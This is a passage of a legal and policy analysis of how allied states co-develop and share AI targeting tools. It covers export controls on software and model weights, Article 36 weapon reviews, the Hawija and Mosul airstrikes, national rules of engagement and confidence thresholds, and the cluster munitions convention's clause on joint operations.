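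On 3 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court (2025) overturned the ban but ordered the minister to reassess the licence within six weeks and determine whether it posed a clear risk of serious violations of the law of war. Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that neither the Arms Trade Treaty nor the European Union's common rules on arms exports require a state to reassess a licence when new information appears. But a state that chooses to reassess must use the criteria in those instruments. Exports stayed suspended in the meantime, according to AP's *Dutch high court orders government to reevaluate license to export F-35* (2025).

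The minister's licence dated from 2016. A general licence for software updates could run for just as long, and by then the model would have little in common with the one that officials assessed. Under the Dutch ruling, a government that never reassessed such a licence would breach neither set of export rules, but if it did reassess the licence, it would have to do so properly. The broad reading of Common Article 1 would remove the advantage of not reassessing.

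### Do export rules reach software and weights?

The Arms Trade Treaty forbids a transfer if the exporting state knows that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, attacks directed against civilians or other listed crimes. Britain says the state must actually know this, while Al-Haq argued that it is enough that the state should have known. If the ban does not apply, the exporter must still assess the risk of serious violations and refuse the transfer if that risk is "overriding".

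But the treaty covers eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks to small arms, along with their ammunition and the parts needed to assemble them, and does not mention software. A vehicle detector installed in a combat aircraft is exported with the aircraft, but the same detector sent as a file to a server in C's headquarters probably falls outside the treaty. The United States has never ratified the treaty.

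National controls are broader. The munitions list agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some 40 exporting states, includes software specially designed for military command, control and intelligence, which covers most targeting tools. The British and European lists follow the Wassenaar list. The European rules also cover software sent electronically, so A would need a licence even though it shipped nothing physical.

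Weights, the numbers a model learns in training, fit these lists less neatly because they are not a program in the ordinary sense. A lawyer could treat them as part of the software, since the software does nothing without them, or as "technology", the information needed to produce or use a controlled item. The weights of A's vehicle detector are probably covered either way, because A trained it for military use. The case is less clear for a general-purpose commercial model that C's officers adapt for targeting, because nobody designed it specially for war. In January 2025 the United States created a separate export control for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. B's labelled images are even harder to classify.

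Even where the rules apply, allies may have waived the licence requirement. In 2024 the three AUKUS countries lifted licensing requirements for much of the defence trade among themselves. This makes sense for engineers who exchange code every day, but it also removes the step at which an official would have asked how the recipient meant to use the code.

### Could one partner hold back an update?

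Like spare parts, updates are supplied repeatedly, and the partner makes a new decision with each delivery. Updates are easier to trace than ejection seats in a common pool, because A can sign every release, record who downloaded it, and build a separate version for each country. B's contribution to a release is harder to isolate. A British ejection seat remains a distinct part after an American factory installs it, but B's images leave no separable piece in the finished weights. B can stop supplying new images, but A would have to retrain the model to remove the old ones.

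Stopping supply would also affect a model differently from an aircraft, which eventually cannot fly without spares. C's copy of the model would keep drawing boxes indefinitely, but it would make more mistakes as the enemy changed its vehicles or camouflage, so suspension might make the strikes less accurate before it reduced their number. Diversion would also be easier, because if A refused C an update, any partner with a copy could pass it on for free without depleting its own stock. The Dutch government's complaint that the Americans would deliver the parts anyway would therefore be stronger here.

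The partners could avoid much of this by using encrypted releases that run only on approved machines and by keeping separate national versions. If they instead merge everyone's code into one shared release, A will be unable to withhold its work from C without withholding it from everyone, as Britain was with the spares pool. The five Arcadia governments have not published their memorandum's terms on withdrawing a component.

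## Checking a tool or a target that a partner supplied

Whatever the partners agree about updates, State C has to decide how far to rely on the tools and targets it receives. The law of war requires its lawyers to review a new weapon or targeting tool before its forces adopt it, and its commander to do everything feasible to verify each target before an attack. If the lawyers miss a fault during months of review, a commander with a minute and a half to verify a target will probably miss it too.

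### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review* that the aim is to keep weapons that would always be unlawful off the battlefield and to attach conditions to those that would be unlawful only in certain uses. Reviewers consider normal or expected use and can ignore far-fetched misuse.

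More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. The US Defense Department reviews weapons as a matter of policy but denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. But an ally's membership is weak evidence that it has reviewed a weapon. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews.

The Red Cross argues that Common Article 1 requires weapons reviews even where Article 36 does not. Buchan partly agrees, because a state can hardly ensure respect for the law of war if it fields weapons without checking them. But that duty would apply only before fielding and cover only the law of war, whereas Article 36 applies from the study stage and covers all international law that binds the state.

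### Is a vehicle detector a means of warfare?

A detector does not kill anyone by itself, so it is not obviously a weapon. Buchan classes such tools as "means" of warfare, a term that lawyers now apply to equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. He gives two Israeli examples. Lavender marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets, and Gospel marks buildings. People make the final decisions with both systems, but he still counts them as means of warfare because they help to identify what to strike. A program that only maps terrain or helps a pilot to navigate is not a means of warfare.

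This view plainly covers State A's model. A network such as Project Arcadia is a harder case, but Buchan quotes a test that includes any surveillance system that collects and processes information used in targeting. That test could cover much of what the five countries plan to connect.

American practice is narrower, because the United States reviews only "weapons or weapons systems". That covers a missile's own targeting sensor, but it may not cover a detector that sends bounding boxes to an analyst. If A were the United States, the model could reach C without any legal review.

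### One project, several reviews

State C could not rely on A's review even if A had done a good one. The Red Cross's guide to Article 36 tells a buyer to conduct its own review, whatever the manufacturer or another state has concluded. Britain conducts its own review even of equipment that an ally's forces already use.

The partners may properly reach different answers in their reviews. A British reviewer looking at a tool that collects data on a whole city has to consider the European Court of Human Rights' rules on mass surveillance, which do not bind Australia. C may also connect the detector to a weapon that A never had in mind, or use it over a kind of road that A did not consider.

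As the developer, A has its own duty under Article 36 to review the model, even if it builds the model only for export. B probably has one too, because the article contains no exception for a partner that supplies only images. Article 36 binds states, so the NATO agency that signed the contract for Maven had no such duty, but each member that has joined the Protocol should review the system before its own officers use it to choose targets. States usually keep these reviews secret, so outsiders cannot tell which members have reviewed Maven.

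The partners can still share most of the work. They could run one series of tests and let each country's lawyers draw their own conclusions from the results, which would cost far less than testing everything three times.

### Testing without the weights

Buchan lists several reasons why AI is hard to review. Developers cannot always explain why a model behaves as it does, its training data may be limited or biased, and it may keep learning after approval. An enemy can also deceive it, for example by altering a school bus so that the software misidentifies it as a military transport.

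Partners add another obstacle when they withhold information. Suppose A refuses to hand over its model's weights, for fear that C will copy or leak the model. C can still review the model without them. C's lawyers could learn nothing from millions of numbers, and even A's engineers might be unable to work out from them why the model flags a bus. C needs to run the model on its own footage, and A could allow that on a sealed computer in C's headquarters.

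Say C films 400 civilian vehicles on the road where it plans to use the tool, and the model flags 20 of them. C has then measured the most important fact about the tool, its 5% error rate on civilian vehicles, without seeing the model's weights. With so much civilian traffic, that rate means about half of the vehicles the model flags on that road are civilian.

The same test gives C little information about buses. If eight of the 400 vehicles were buses and the model flagged four of them, the true rate for buses could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. C would have to suspect a problem and film many more buses to measure the rate precisely. A already has this information in its test results, so C loses more if A withholds those results than if it withholds the weights.

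A may have good reasons for keeping the test images secret, since they could reveal how well its sensors see or where its drones have flown. But it could still release the results broken down by vehicle type, weather and altitude. If A refuses, C's reviewers can impose limits. Buchan suggests that when experts cannot vouch for a system, reviewers should restrict it to defensive use, predictable surroundings or direct human control, and reject it if those limits are impossible or inadequate. He gives the example of an armed robot vehicle that reliably tells soldiers from civilians only at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather. He would have reviewers give commanders a checklist of such conditions. For A's model, the checklist could rule out roads with heavy civilian traffic.

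### Retraining after approval

A review covers only the version of a tool that the reviewers examined, and AUKUS partners have already retrained models in flight. Lawyers disagree about when a changed tool counts as new and needs another review. Buchan would require one only after a material change. Modifying software that defends a state's own networks so that it attacks an enemy's would qualify, but making a drone lighter would not. Britain's policy is to review a system again after any change in its use or capability, and Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons to cover their whole life.

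A retrained detector falls somewhere between Buchan's two examples. Suppose the new version flags seven of the eight buses in C's test but only eight of the other 392 vehicles. Total false flags have fallen from 20 to 15, so A could truthfully announce an improvement, even though the detector now flags nearly every bus. C would notice only if it repeated the test and counted buses separately. For a co-developed model, the partners could agree on a fixed set of tests that every release must pass, and send a release back to the lawyers if the results for any type of vehicle get worse.

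An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, also calls for a rule on when to repeat reviews of decision-support tools. It notes that a supplier can change while the doctrine stays the same, and cites the American government's decision in February 2026 to end its contract with the AI company Anthropic. A dispute between one partner and a company could therefore lead to a different model being used in a shared tool, even if the tool's name and interface stayed the same.

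### Ninety seconds and a score of 0.94

The same essay describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to decide whether to strike a target that a partner's model has recommended with a confidence score of 0.94. The legal officer has 30 of those seconds to give advice. The partner's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have studied activity around the target for sixteen hours. The commander asks whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies, puts one improvised question to the partner's staff, and approves the strike. It goes well, which the essay attributes partly to luck.

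Article 57 requires commanders to do what is feasible, which does not include redoing an ally's intelligence work. In a coalition they must often rely on someone else's report, as the inquiry into New Zealand's 2010 raid accepted. But reliance is reasonable only if the commander has no particular cause for doubt and has used whatever checks time allowed. A commander has cause for doubt if the partner's database is known to contain old entries, or if weapon reviewers in the commander's own country attached a warning to the tool.

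The score of 0.94 is much less reassuring than it looks. Some models' scores do not match how often their classifications are correct. Even if A's testers had confirmed the score on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, it would mislead on C's road for the same reason as the 95% figure. If the vehicles look much the same in both places, a confirmed score of 0.94 would mean only a 45% chance that a target on C's road is military.

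The 90 seconds justify less checking only if the situation imposes them. When a missile launcher is about to drive away, less checking is feasible and the law accepts that. If C's headquarters chose the pace because the software could keep up with it, C created the time pressure itself and has a poor excuse for checking less. Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, lawyers who study decision-support systems in targeting, have warned that the speed and scale of these systems can displace the human judgement that the rules about precautions depend on.

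The Cove essay drafts five procedures that units could try. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the score, the model's name and the data source, and the commander acknowledges each. Another requires a second officer to agree when a set condition is met, which could be that a partner's tool made the recommendation. In probably the most useful one, the legal officer asks whether the evidence shows a lawful target independently of the AI. If it does, a flaw in the model matters much less. If it does not, the commander knows that the strike depends on a tool that nobody in the room has tested, and can refuse the strike.

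### Hawija

In June 2015, two years before the Pentagon started Project Maven, the Netherlands bombed a target in Iraq that it had no means of checking. Dutch F-16s were flying with the American-led coalition against Islamic State, which was building car bombs in two warehouses in the industrial zone of Hawija. US Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015) records how the coalition chose the target. The CIA agreed that the site probably belonged to Islamic State but noted that a strike could harm the neighbourhood next to it. On 29 May the coalition's commander approved the target for an expedited strike.

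Two Dutch F-16s bombed the warehouses on the night of 2 June. The bombs set off a large store of explosives, and the blast destroyed 111 buildings around the target and 25 in a residential area about 150 metres to the north. At least 70 civilians died. In *Committee Sorgdrager*, the Dutch peace organisation PAX, which interviewed more than 100 survivors, puts the toll at 85 or more.

The planners had predicted no civilian deaths, but their method for estimating harm left out secondary explosions, in which a bomb sets off something stored at the target. According to the American instruction on the method, nobody could consistently predict such explosions, and commanders should bear the extra risk in mind. The US investigator found the strike lawful and proportionate, partly because attacks on 13 other bomb-making sites had caused no comparable damage. That record is a fair answer to criticism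 made in hindsight, but the method is least informative for targets where explosives are stored, because it leaves out the harm they could cause.

The Dutch public learned only in 2019 that its air force had carried out the strike. The government then appointed a commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, which reported in January 2025 and published an addendum a year later. According to the addendum (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026), the intelligence services had missed the large store of explosives, and American and Dutch personnel should both have known that people lived in the industrial zone. The commission held that the American commander had knowingly taken a risk. It credited the Dutch with one precaution, moving the attack from 9 p.m. to midnight.

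It was much more critical of how the Netherlands had prepared to judge targets. The Dutch had a "red card holder" at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, an officer who decided whether a Dutch strike complied with the law of war and Dutch rules of engagement. The Americans had expected partners to send legal and intelligence experts too, but the Netherlands sent neither a lawyer nor an intelligence officer to support him. Only the Five Eyes countries shared intelligence with each other, so he had to take the American information on trust. In October 2014 a Dutch officer in Qatar wrote about an earlier strike that he had to assume the estimate of civilian harm was correct because he was not allowed to see it.

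That same month, Dutch military intelligence warned the chief of defence that Dutch staff could not see the data behind the targets. In November it estimated that a stronger position would take dozens of extra posts and several million euros. The government had already told parliament how many people it would send, and the intelligence service could not spare more without weakening other missions. Dutch intelligence staff did not join the coalition's target development work until mid-2016.

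Four days passed between the commander's approval and the attack on Hawija, long enough for a Dutch lawyer and an intelligence officer to ask what the warehouses held and who lived nearby, though the Americans might not have answered. The red card holder may have done everything feasible with the resources he had. But the Dutch state decided what those resources were, and it would be odd if a state could reduce its duty to verify targets by not sending anyone able to do so.

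The Dutch also handled the aftermath poorly. The commander of the Dutch detachment phoned The Hague within hours to report possible civilian deaths, but left them out of his after-action report because he had no hard evidence. Prosecutors, who must investigate any suspicion of civilian deaths, learned of the possible deaths eight months later. The defence ministry told the commission that footage from a Dutch flight over the town on the morning after the blast had been overwritten. The footage turned up at an air base in March 2025 and showed that the blast had flattened the industrial zone and destroyed part of a residential district. The commission reopened its inquiry and concluded that ministry officials and military personnel had obstructed its search for the truth.

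The defence minister summarised two other, less critical inquiries for parliament in February 2026 (Ministerie van Defensie, *Brief van de Minister van Defensie*, 2026). One found no sign that anyone had deliberately withheld the footage. The other cleared the detachment commander, who had filled in the report as his colleagues always did. Members of that second inquiry had read more than 500 such reports and found a suspicion of civilian casualties in only one. The minister accepted this as vindication, but a single suspicion in more than 500 reports also suggests that the form was close to useless for finding civilian deaths.

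The cabinet apologised in March 2025, and in January 2026 the minister, Ruben Brekelmans, repeated the apology in person in Hawija. The government still maintains the strike was lawful. It has paid for reconstruction projects and promised more, but has refused individual payments. Victims and relatives have sued the state. As of July 2026, the court had yet to decide whether the state had acted unlawfully (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026). A ruling against the state could lead to individual damages.

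Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* describes the reforms the cabinet promised after the first report. The Netherlands will seek letters of intent from its regular military partners on how they will limit and report civilian harm. It will also check before, during and after each operation what it can make public. Later commitments include involving legal and intelligence experts in the approval of every strike, and telling parliament at the start of a mission how much of its own intelligence the Netherlands has. These measures directly address the empty posts in Qatar, but the Netherlands remains outside Five Eyes, and Brekelmans acknowledged that it will probably keep relying on others for intelligence.

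### Mosul

In March 2026 the Dutch government accepted responsibility for the deaths of seven civilians in another strike, on a building at the University of Mosul in March 2016. American intelligence had identified the building as temporary housing for Islamic State members and their families. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*, Dutch investigators found that nobody had updated that intelligence or the estimate of civilian harm for seven weeks. Islamic State had apparently left, and two families were moving out to escape nearby bombing when the Dutch aircraft struck.

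The monitoring group Airwars raised the deaths with the US military in 2017. US Central Command called the allegation "non-credible" for lack of information, so nobody told the Netherlands, which learned of the allegation from journalists in 2023. Dutch investigators then visited the site and interviewed witnesses. The ministry sent its findings to the families on 25 March 2026 with an apology and an offer of compensation, according to the families' lawyers in Prakken d'Oliveira's *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul*. Dutch members of parliament have since asked why victims in Hawija should be treated differently.

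Central Command still calls the allegation non-credible, which contradicts the official Dutch finding on the same strike. The Dutch finding deserves more weight. Just Security cites an internal American review of 21 cases in which analysts assessed a strike from aerial video and investigators later looked for civilian casualties on the ground. The video assessments had missed casualties in 19 of them.

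### What better software could prevent

Software could have helped in both cases. A targeting system can show the age of every report and block a strike when the latest one is too old. It can recalculate the expected harm on the day of the strike, store the footage where an investigator will find it, and send any allegation directly to the state whose aircraft dropped the bomb. For a bomb factory, it could calculate how much explosive the building would have to contain for the blast to reach the nearest houses. A red card holder could have raised that figure with the Americans without seeing any of their intelligence.

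But people would still have to set the limits that a program enforces. The intelligence for the Mosul strike was seven weeks old, which was within the coalition's limit, so a program enforcing that limit would have let the strike go ahead. No program could have reported explosives that none of the sources had noticed, and installing a program would not have given the Dutch a lawyer in Qatar.

AI tools would probably make reliance on trust worse. The Dutch officer who could not see the estimate of civilian harm at least knew it was missing. An officer using a partner's AI tool sees live video, a box and a score, and may feel well informed even though the partner still holds the test results and sources. Originator control may also bar the partner from sharing them.

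The Mosul dispute could affect a shared targeting model if the partners retrain it on the results of past strikes, because someone would have to label each strike by whether it killed civilians. The American record lists no credible civilian harm from the Mosul strike, while the Dutch record lists seven deaths. If the partners used the American label, the training data would count a strike based on seven-week-old intelligence as a success, and the Dutch air force could receive the resulting model in the next update.

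## Different national rules of engagement in one system

The Dutch and American records of the Mosul strike differ ten years later. Allies also disagree before a strike about what their forces may attack, how sure they must be and who must approve it. When each state planned with its own staff and maps, most of these differences stayed inside national headquarters. A shared targeting tool shows every ally the same list of vehicles, and someone has to choose the rules that produce it.

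### Four kinds of difference

Allies may have joined different treaties. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the convention that bans anti-personnel mines, while Norway stayed in. ThePrint, an Indian news site, links the withdrawals to Russian threats. A planning tool that proposes obstacles along a border could now suggest minefields to Finnish engineers but not to Norwegian ones.

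Allies may also read the same law differently. Additional Protocol I allows attacks on objects that make an effective contribution to "military action". The United States accepts a similar test as custom but, unlike most of its allies, reads it to include "war-sustaining" activity, such as oil exports that pay for an enemy's army. In January 2016 American aircraft bombed a building in Mosul because Islamic State kept its cash there, a target that many allied lawyers would have found hard to approve.

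A third source of difference is rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and how a state's forces may use force. They may be stricter than the law but not looser. In 2008 *Der Spiegel* reported that German special forces in Afghanistan had tracked down a Taliban commander suspected of organising a bombing that killed more than 70 people, but had let him escape. German rules at the time forbade lethal force unless an attack was under way or imminent. Other allies in the same NATO operation could have killed him once they identified him.

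A national caveat is a limit a state puts on what its forces may do in a multinational operation, and it can rule out a whole task. During NATO's 2011 air campaign in Libya, the Netherlands sent F-16s to enforce the no-fly zone but would not let them bomb ground targets.

Some of these differences can be removed faster than others. A government can lift a caveat with a phone call, but leaving the mine convention takes six months, and longer for a state already at war. Anyone who configures a shared tool therefore needs to know where each limit comes from, because a commander may be able to get a caveat lifted but cannot get permission to break a treaty.

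### Agreed rules, caveats and the red card

NATO has a common catalogue of numbered rules of engagement. A commander asks for the rules that an operation needs, and the North Atlantic Council authorises them by consensus. Each member's forces must still obey their own national law, so in practice they follow whichever is stricter. Governments are supposed to declare their caveats in advance, but commanders in Afghanistan sometimes discovered one only when a government refused a request.

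The alliance's targeting doctrine, AJP-3.9, divides the targeting cycle into six phases, one of which is the commander's decision. The Council approves the broad types of target, and a board at the joint headquarters reviews the list. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, points out that this process depends on pauses in which commanders decide, and that autonomous systems exist to remove such pauses.

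The last national check is the red card, which a Dutch officer held at the time of Hawija. The holder can refuse a target only on behalf of their own state, so the coalition may then give it to another state.

The Libya operation used all of these devices. The Council agreed on the operation, but only eight members bombed targets on the ground. Those eight kept red card holders at the air operations centre in Italy. NATO told a United Nations commission of inquiry that it had struck only where it expected no civilian deaths or injuries. The commission examined 20 strikes and found that five of them had killed a total of 60 civilians, so even a limit of zero expected harm does not prevent harm that planners fail to foresee.

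In the Kosovo war of 1999, allied governments objected to targets for the whole alliance, not only for their own forces. French President Jacques Chirac later took credit for sparing bridges in Belgrade. The United States responded partly by planning its stealth bomber and cruise missile missions separately, in documents that most allies did not see. A veto over all members' strikes may thus push the best-equipped member to work alone.

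### Turning the rules into settings

At least four parts of a state's rules can become settings in a targeting tool. The first is the list of target classes, the kinds of object the tool may report. Choosing these classes has so far been fairly simple for weapons that fire by themselves. Sari (2026), an international lawyer, notes that forces have used such weapons mainly against things that are military by nature, such as missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Vehicles on a road are harder to classify, since a civilian lorry becomes a lawful target if it is carrying ammunition. A list of classes can include or exclude lorries, but it cannot specify what a lorry is being used for.

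The second setting is the confidence threshold. The third is the number of civilian deaths that planners may expect from a strike before they need higher approval or must call it off. States set very different limits on expected deaths. NATO's limit in Libya was zero, while American commanders were reportedly ready to consider up to 50 civilian casualties in the strike on the cash store in Mosul.

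The fourth setting determines who, if anyone, must approve a strike. In some weapons this is already close to a menu option. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) explains that some weapons could run fully autonomously, and only policy limits them to semi-autonomous use, in which a person chooses the target. In a co-developed system, the partner who administers the software could change this setting for all the partners.

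Suppose the three states in the running example have the following rules.

| Setting | State A | State B | State C | Strictest of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target classes | Military vehicles and oil tankers | Military vehicles | Military vehicles | Military vehicles |
| Confidence threshold | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Expected civilian deaths | Up to 5 | Up to 2 | None | None |
| Approval | Duty officer | Duty officer | Colonel | Colonel |

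No state has chosen the combination in the last column. C accepts a lower score because a colonel looks at every target, and B trusts a duty officer because the score is high. If the software applies the strictest version of each rule, it will block some strikes that each state's own rules allow. B could not hit a military vehicle that scored 0.97 if planners expected one civilian death, and C could not hit a vehicle that scored 0.85, even with no expected deaths and a colonel's approval.

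### 0.80 or 0.95

At a threshold of 0.80, A's model flags 1,000 vehicles on a stretch of road as military, 50 of them wrongly. At 0.95 it flags 600, six of them wrongly. The stricter setting avoids 44 errors but misses 356 military vehicles that the looser one catches, about eight for every error avoided.

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 cuts the share of wrong flags from 5% to 1%. The choice between the two settings affects only the 400 vehicles that score between 0.80 and 0.95, and 44 of these, about one in nine, are civilian. A commander who approves them because "the tool is 95% accurate" is relying on an average that includes the 600 vehicles scoring above 0.95, where errors are much rarer.

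C could also lower the threshold without striking everything the model flags. Analysts spending five minutes on each of those 400 vehicles would need about 33 hours to review them all. If they caught nine in ten wrong flags, they would approve four or five civilian vehicles as targets instead of 44, and C would keep most of the 356 military ones. The law of war requires C to do what is feasible to verify each target but sets no minimum score, so a state with a low threshold and enough analysts may be more careful than a state with a high threshold and no analysts.

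Which state's threshold applies depends first on whose forces fire, because rules of engagement are a state's orders to its own forces. If C's aircraft carry out the strike, C's threshold of 0.80 applies, and B's officers cannot impose 0.95 on them. If C's headquarters passes the target to a B aircraft, B's crew must refuse a vehicle that scored 0.85, even though C could lawfully attack it. The tool therefore has to send the score with the target. Otherwise B's crew will see that an ally approved the target and assume it meets B's rules.

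B also controls its own sensor feed and can share it on condition that C uses it only against vehicles that score at least 0.95. C's commander would then see 600 boxes when B's drone is overhead and 1,000 when C's own drone is. That would be awkward, but the software could do it. NATO's Maven already has tags that keep a member's image out of the targeting workflow.

The third possibility is that nobody decides. A's engineers ship the model with the threshold at 0.80 because that worked well in their tests, and every partner leaves it there. The Cove essay argues that this is roughly what happens to Australians, who in practice work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool. It documents no case, but the claim is believable because Australia has not published its own standard for AI-recommended targets. The essay recommends that the legal officer ask whether Australian rules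 of engagement authorise the strike, whatever standard the tool reflects. A default setting has no legal authority over State C, so C cannot justify a strike by saying that A chose the number.

### Allied positions on autonomous weapons

The differences over who must approve a strike stem from governments' broader positions on autonomy. American policy is in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Under the directive, users of these weapons must follow the law of war, applicable treaties and the rules of engagement, and senior officials must approve most new types in advance.

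A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That period ended in early September, but no new version appears to be public as of early December. CSIS wants the revised definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. That change would bring a future version of Maven under the directive if it could order strikes by itself.

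Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition, which Congress may be the first to supply. A Senate committee has attempted this in a bill that would require a way for operators to intervene or stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind each selected target. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion, and the Senate text may not make it into the final law.

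The German position sounds much stricter than the American one. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to work for an international ban. That government left office in 2025, but its successor joined other states that September in calling for negotiations on a treaty. The German and American positions conflict less than they seem to, though Oktenli treats them as a documented clash. Because of the word "entirely", the 2021 agreement does not clearly reject an American weapon that an officer activates in a defined area and can switch off.

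The 2025 call came from 39 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, and three observer states. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which its delegate read out in Geneva, describes a draft text as a sufficient basis for negotiations. The draft would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others. The statement refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", although the Cove essay describes the 42 states as advocates of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the United States rejects. The statement's wording is closer to the American formula, presumably on purpose.

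*UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36, counts 14 NATO members among the 42 states that agreed, but its list has 16, half the alliance. New Zealand was the only Five Eyes country to join, so all three AUKUS states stayed out. Britain's absence is odd, since its defence ministry has written of "meaningful human control". Australia has instead co-sponsored working papers with the United States and Britain.

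A common rule is still years away. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, counted more than 70 states in favour of negotiations by the end of a session in March 2026. But Russia blocked formal negotiations in November, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The countries instead gave themselves two more years to suggest rules, which NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports could be binding or optional. Until then, allies who build a system together will have to settle their differences in the system itself.

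### Declared thresholds and a strictest-rule default

Oktenli proposes that, before allies field a shared autonomous capability, each declare its threshold for lethal action in a form that software can read. The system would default to the most restrictive threshold declared and log which threshold it applied at the moment of action. Allies would rehearse disagreements in exercises.

His reason is that nobody has settled in advance who is accountable when thresholds differ: the state whose platform fired, the state whose sensors cued it, or the commander who configured the network. This overstates the gap for state responsibility, because the strike is the act of the state whose forces carried it out, and the others answer for their own contributions. But he is right that a cautious ally could discover afterwards that its sensors had helped with a strike its own rules forbade, and that no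 record showed which rule the system had used.

Declaring thresholds is the most useful part of the proposal, but a score is the wrong thing to declare, because the share of wrong flags also depends on the traffic. With ten times as many civilian vehicles on the road, the tool would flag 594 military and 60 civilian vehicles at 0.95. About 9% of the flags at this strict setting would then be wrong, a larger share than at the loose setting on the quiet road. Retraining also changes what a score means. Governments should declare the largest share of wrong flags they will accept, and the partners should work out the matching score for each place and each version of the model.

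Secrecy is a serious problem for the proposal to default to the strictest national rule. Global Security Review's *allied autonomy is creating a new seam in extended deterrence* warns that systems acting under visibly different national rules would show adversaries where the alliance hesitates. A common default would hide those differences, but it would also make each secret rule more valuable to an enemy who learned it. If one ally forbids strikes within 200 metres of a hospital and the others do not, an enemy who learns of the rule today can park tanks there and be safe only from that ally. Under a strictest-rule default, the tanks would be safe from every ally.

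Allies also keep their rules secret from each other, as New Zealand does with some of its caveats. The software could hold every state's rules and show only the word "blocked", not whose rule applied. But a partner that submitted enough targets could work out the rules from which ones were blocked.

The proposal handles speed better. In the first day of the Iran war, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets, about one every 86 seconds. No red card holder could examine targets at that rate, but software can compare two numbers almost instantly. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) recommends that NATO delegate command authority in advance for situations that leave no time to consult. With declared thresholds, commanders would at least know what each government had agreed to beforehand. But if authority is delegated and every setting is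 satisfied, a strike might go ahead without anyone looking at the target.

Some national objections cannot be written into a system's settings. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) writes that under British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether Britain should carry it out. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a local community against it. A government may not know that it objects until it learns, for example, that the target's brother is negotiating a ceasefire.

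The strongest argument against a strictest-rule default is the military harm it does. In the example, it spares 356 vehicles, some of which will go on to shell allied troops or the civilians whom the operation is meant to protect. The state whose rule spares them may have no soldiers on the road. A NATO caveat or red card limits the forces of the state that uses it, so Dutch caution in Libya did not stop the French from bombing. A strictest-rule default would extend each ally's limits to all the others, much as the vetoes over Kosovo did. The United States would probably respond much as it did then, by running its own copy of the tool outside the shared system.

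The system could avoid most of these problems by applying the strictest rules among only the states whose aircraft, sensors or officers take part in a given strike. B's 0.95 threshold would apply when B's drone supplies the picture, but not when B has only contributed training images. To use its own threshold, C would have to use its own drone. The partners would still have to agree whether a state that hosts the server counts as taking part.

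Logging is worthwhile under any of these rules and takes few resources. If an investigator can see from the log that the system applied a threshold of 0.80 to a strike on a bus, using a feed for which B required 0.95, the investigator knows at once that somebody overrode B's condition or failed to enter it.

### A precedent in the cluster munitions treaty

Allies have already written a treaty clause for partners with different rules. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, and also bans helping anyone use them. Britain, Canada, Germany and Australia wanted to join but expected to keep fighting alongside the United States, which did not want to join. Article 21 allows a party to take part in military operations with a non-party that might do things the convention forbids the party to do.

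Along with this permission, a party has a duty to tell its partners about its obligations and make its best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions. It may not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer them itself, or "expressly request" their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munition. A British officer in a joint headquarters may therefore ask for air support and learn later that an American aircraft dropped cluster bombs, but may not ask for cluster bombs when the choice is entirely British.

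States and campaigners disagree about how much help the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows its members to give in joint operations with allies outside the treaty. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners argue that the ban on assistance still applies during these operations. Australia's law lets allied forces keep cluster munitions on its territory, and Canada's lets its officers direct operations in which allies may use them. Both countries read the treaty's clause on joint operations as permission to help. A similar clause in an AI agreement would be open to the same dispute, so its drafters should list the forms of help it covers, such as hosting or tuning a model and supplying sensor feeds.

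Three parts of Article 21 would work well for a shared targeting tool. Partners could operate together despite different thresholds, each would have to notify the others of its limits, and none could ask an ally to carry out a strike that the requesting partner's own rules forbid. The notification duty is close to Oktenli's declaration but lacks the declaration's default, which binds everybody.

The exclusive control test would not work for a shared AI system. It works for bombs because one officer can usually choose which munition an aircraft carries. In the running example, A set the default threshold, B's feed determined which vehicles came into view, and C's commander approved the strike. None of them had exclusive control over the choice of target, so under the wording of Article 21 each could have asked for the strike without breaking the rule.

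## Agreements on sharing data and intelligence

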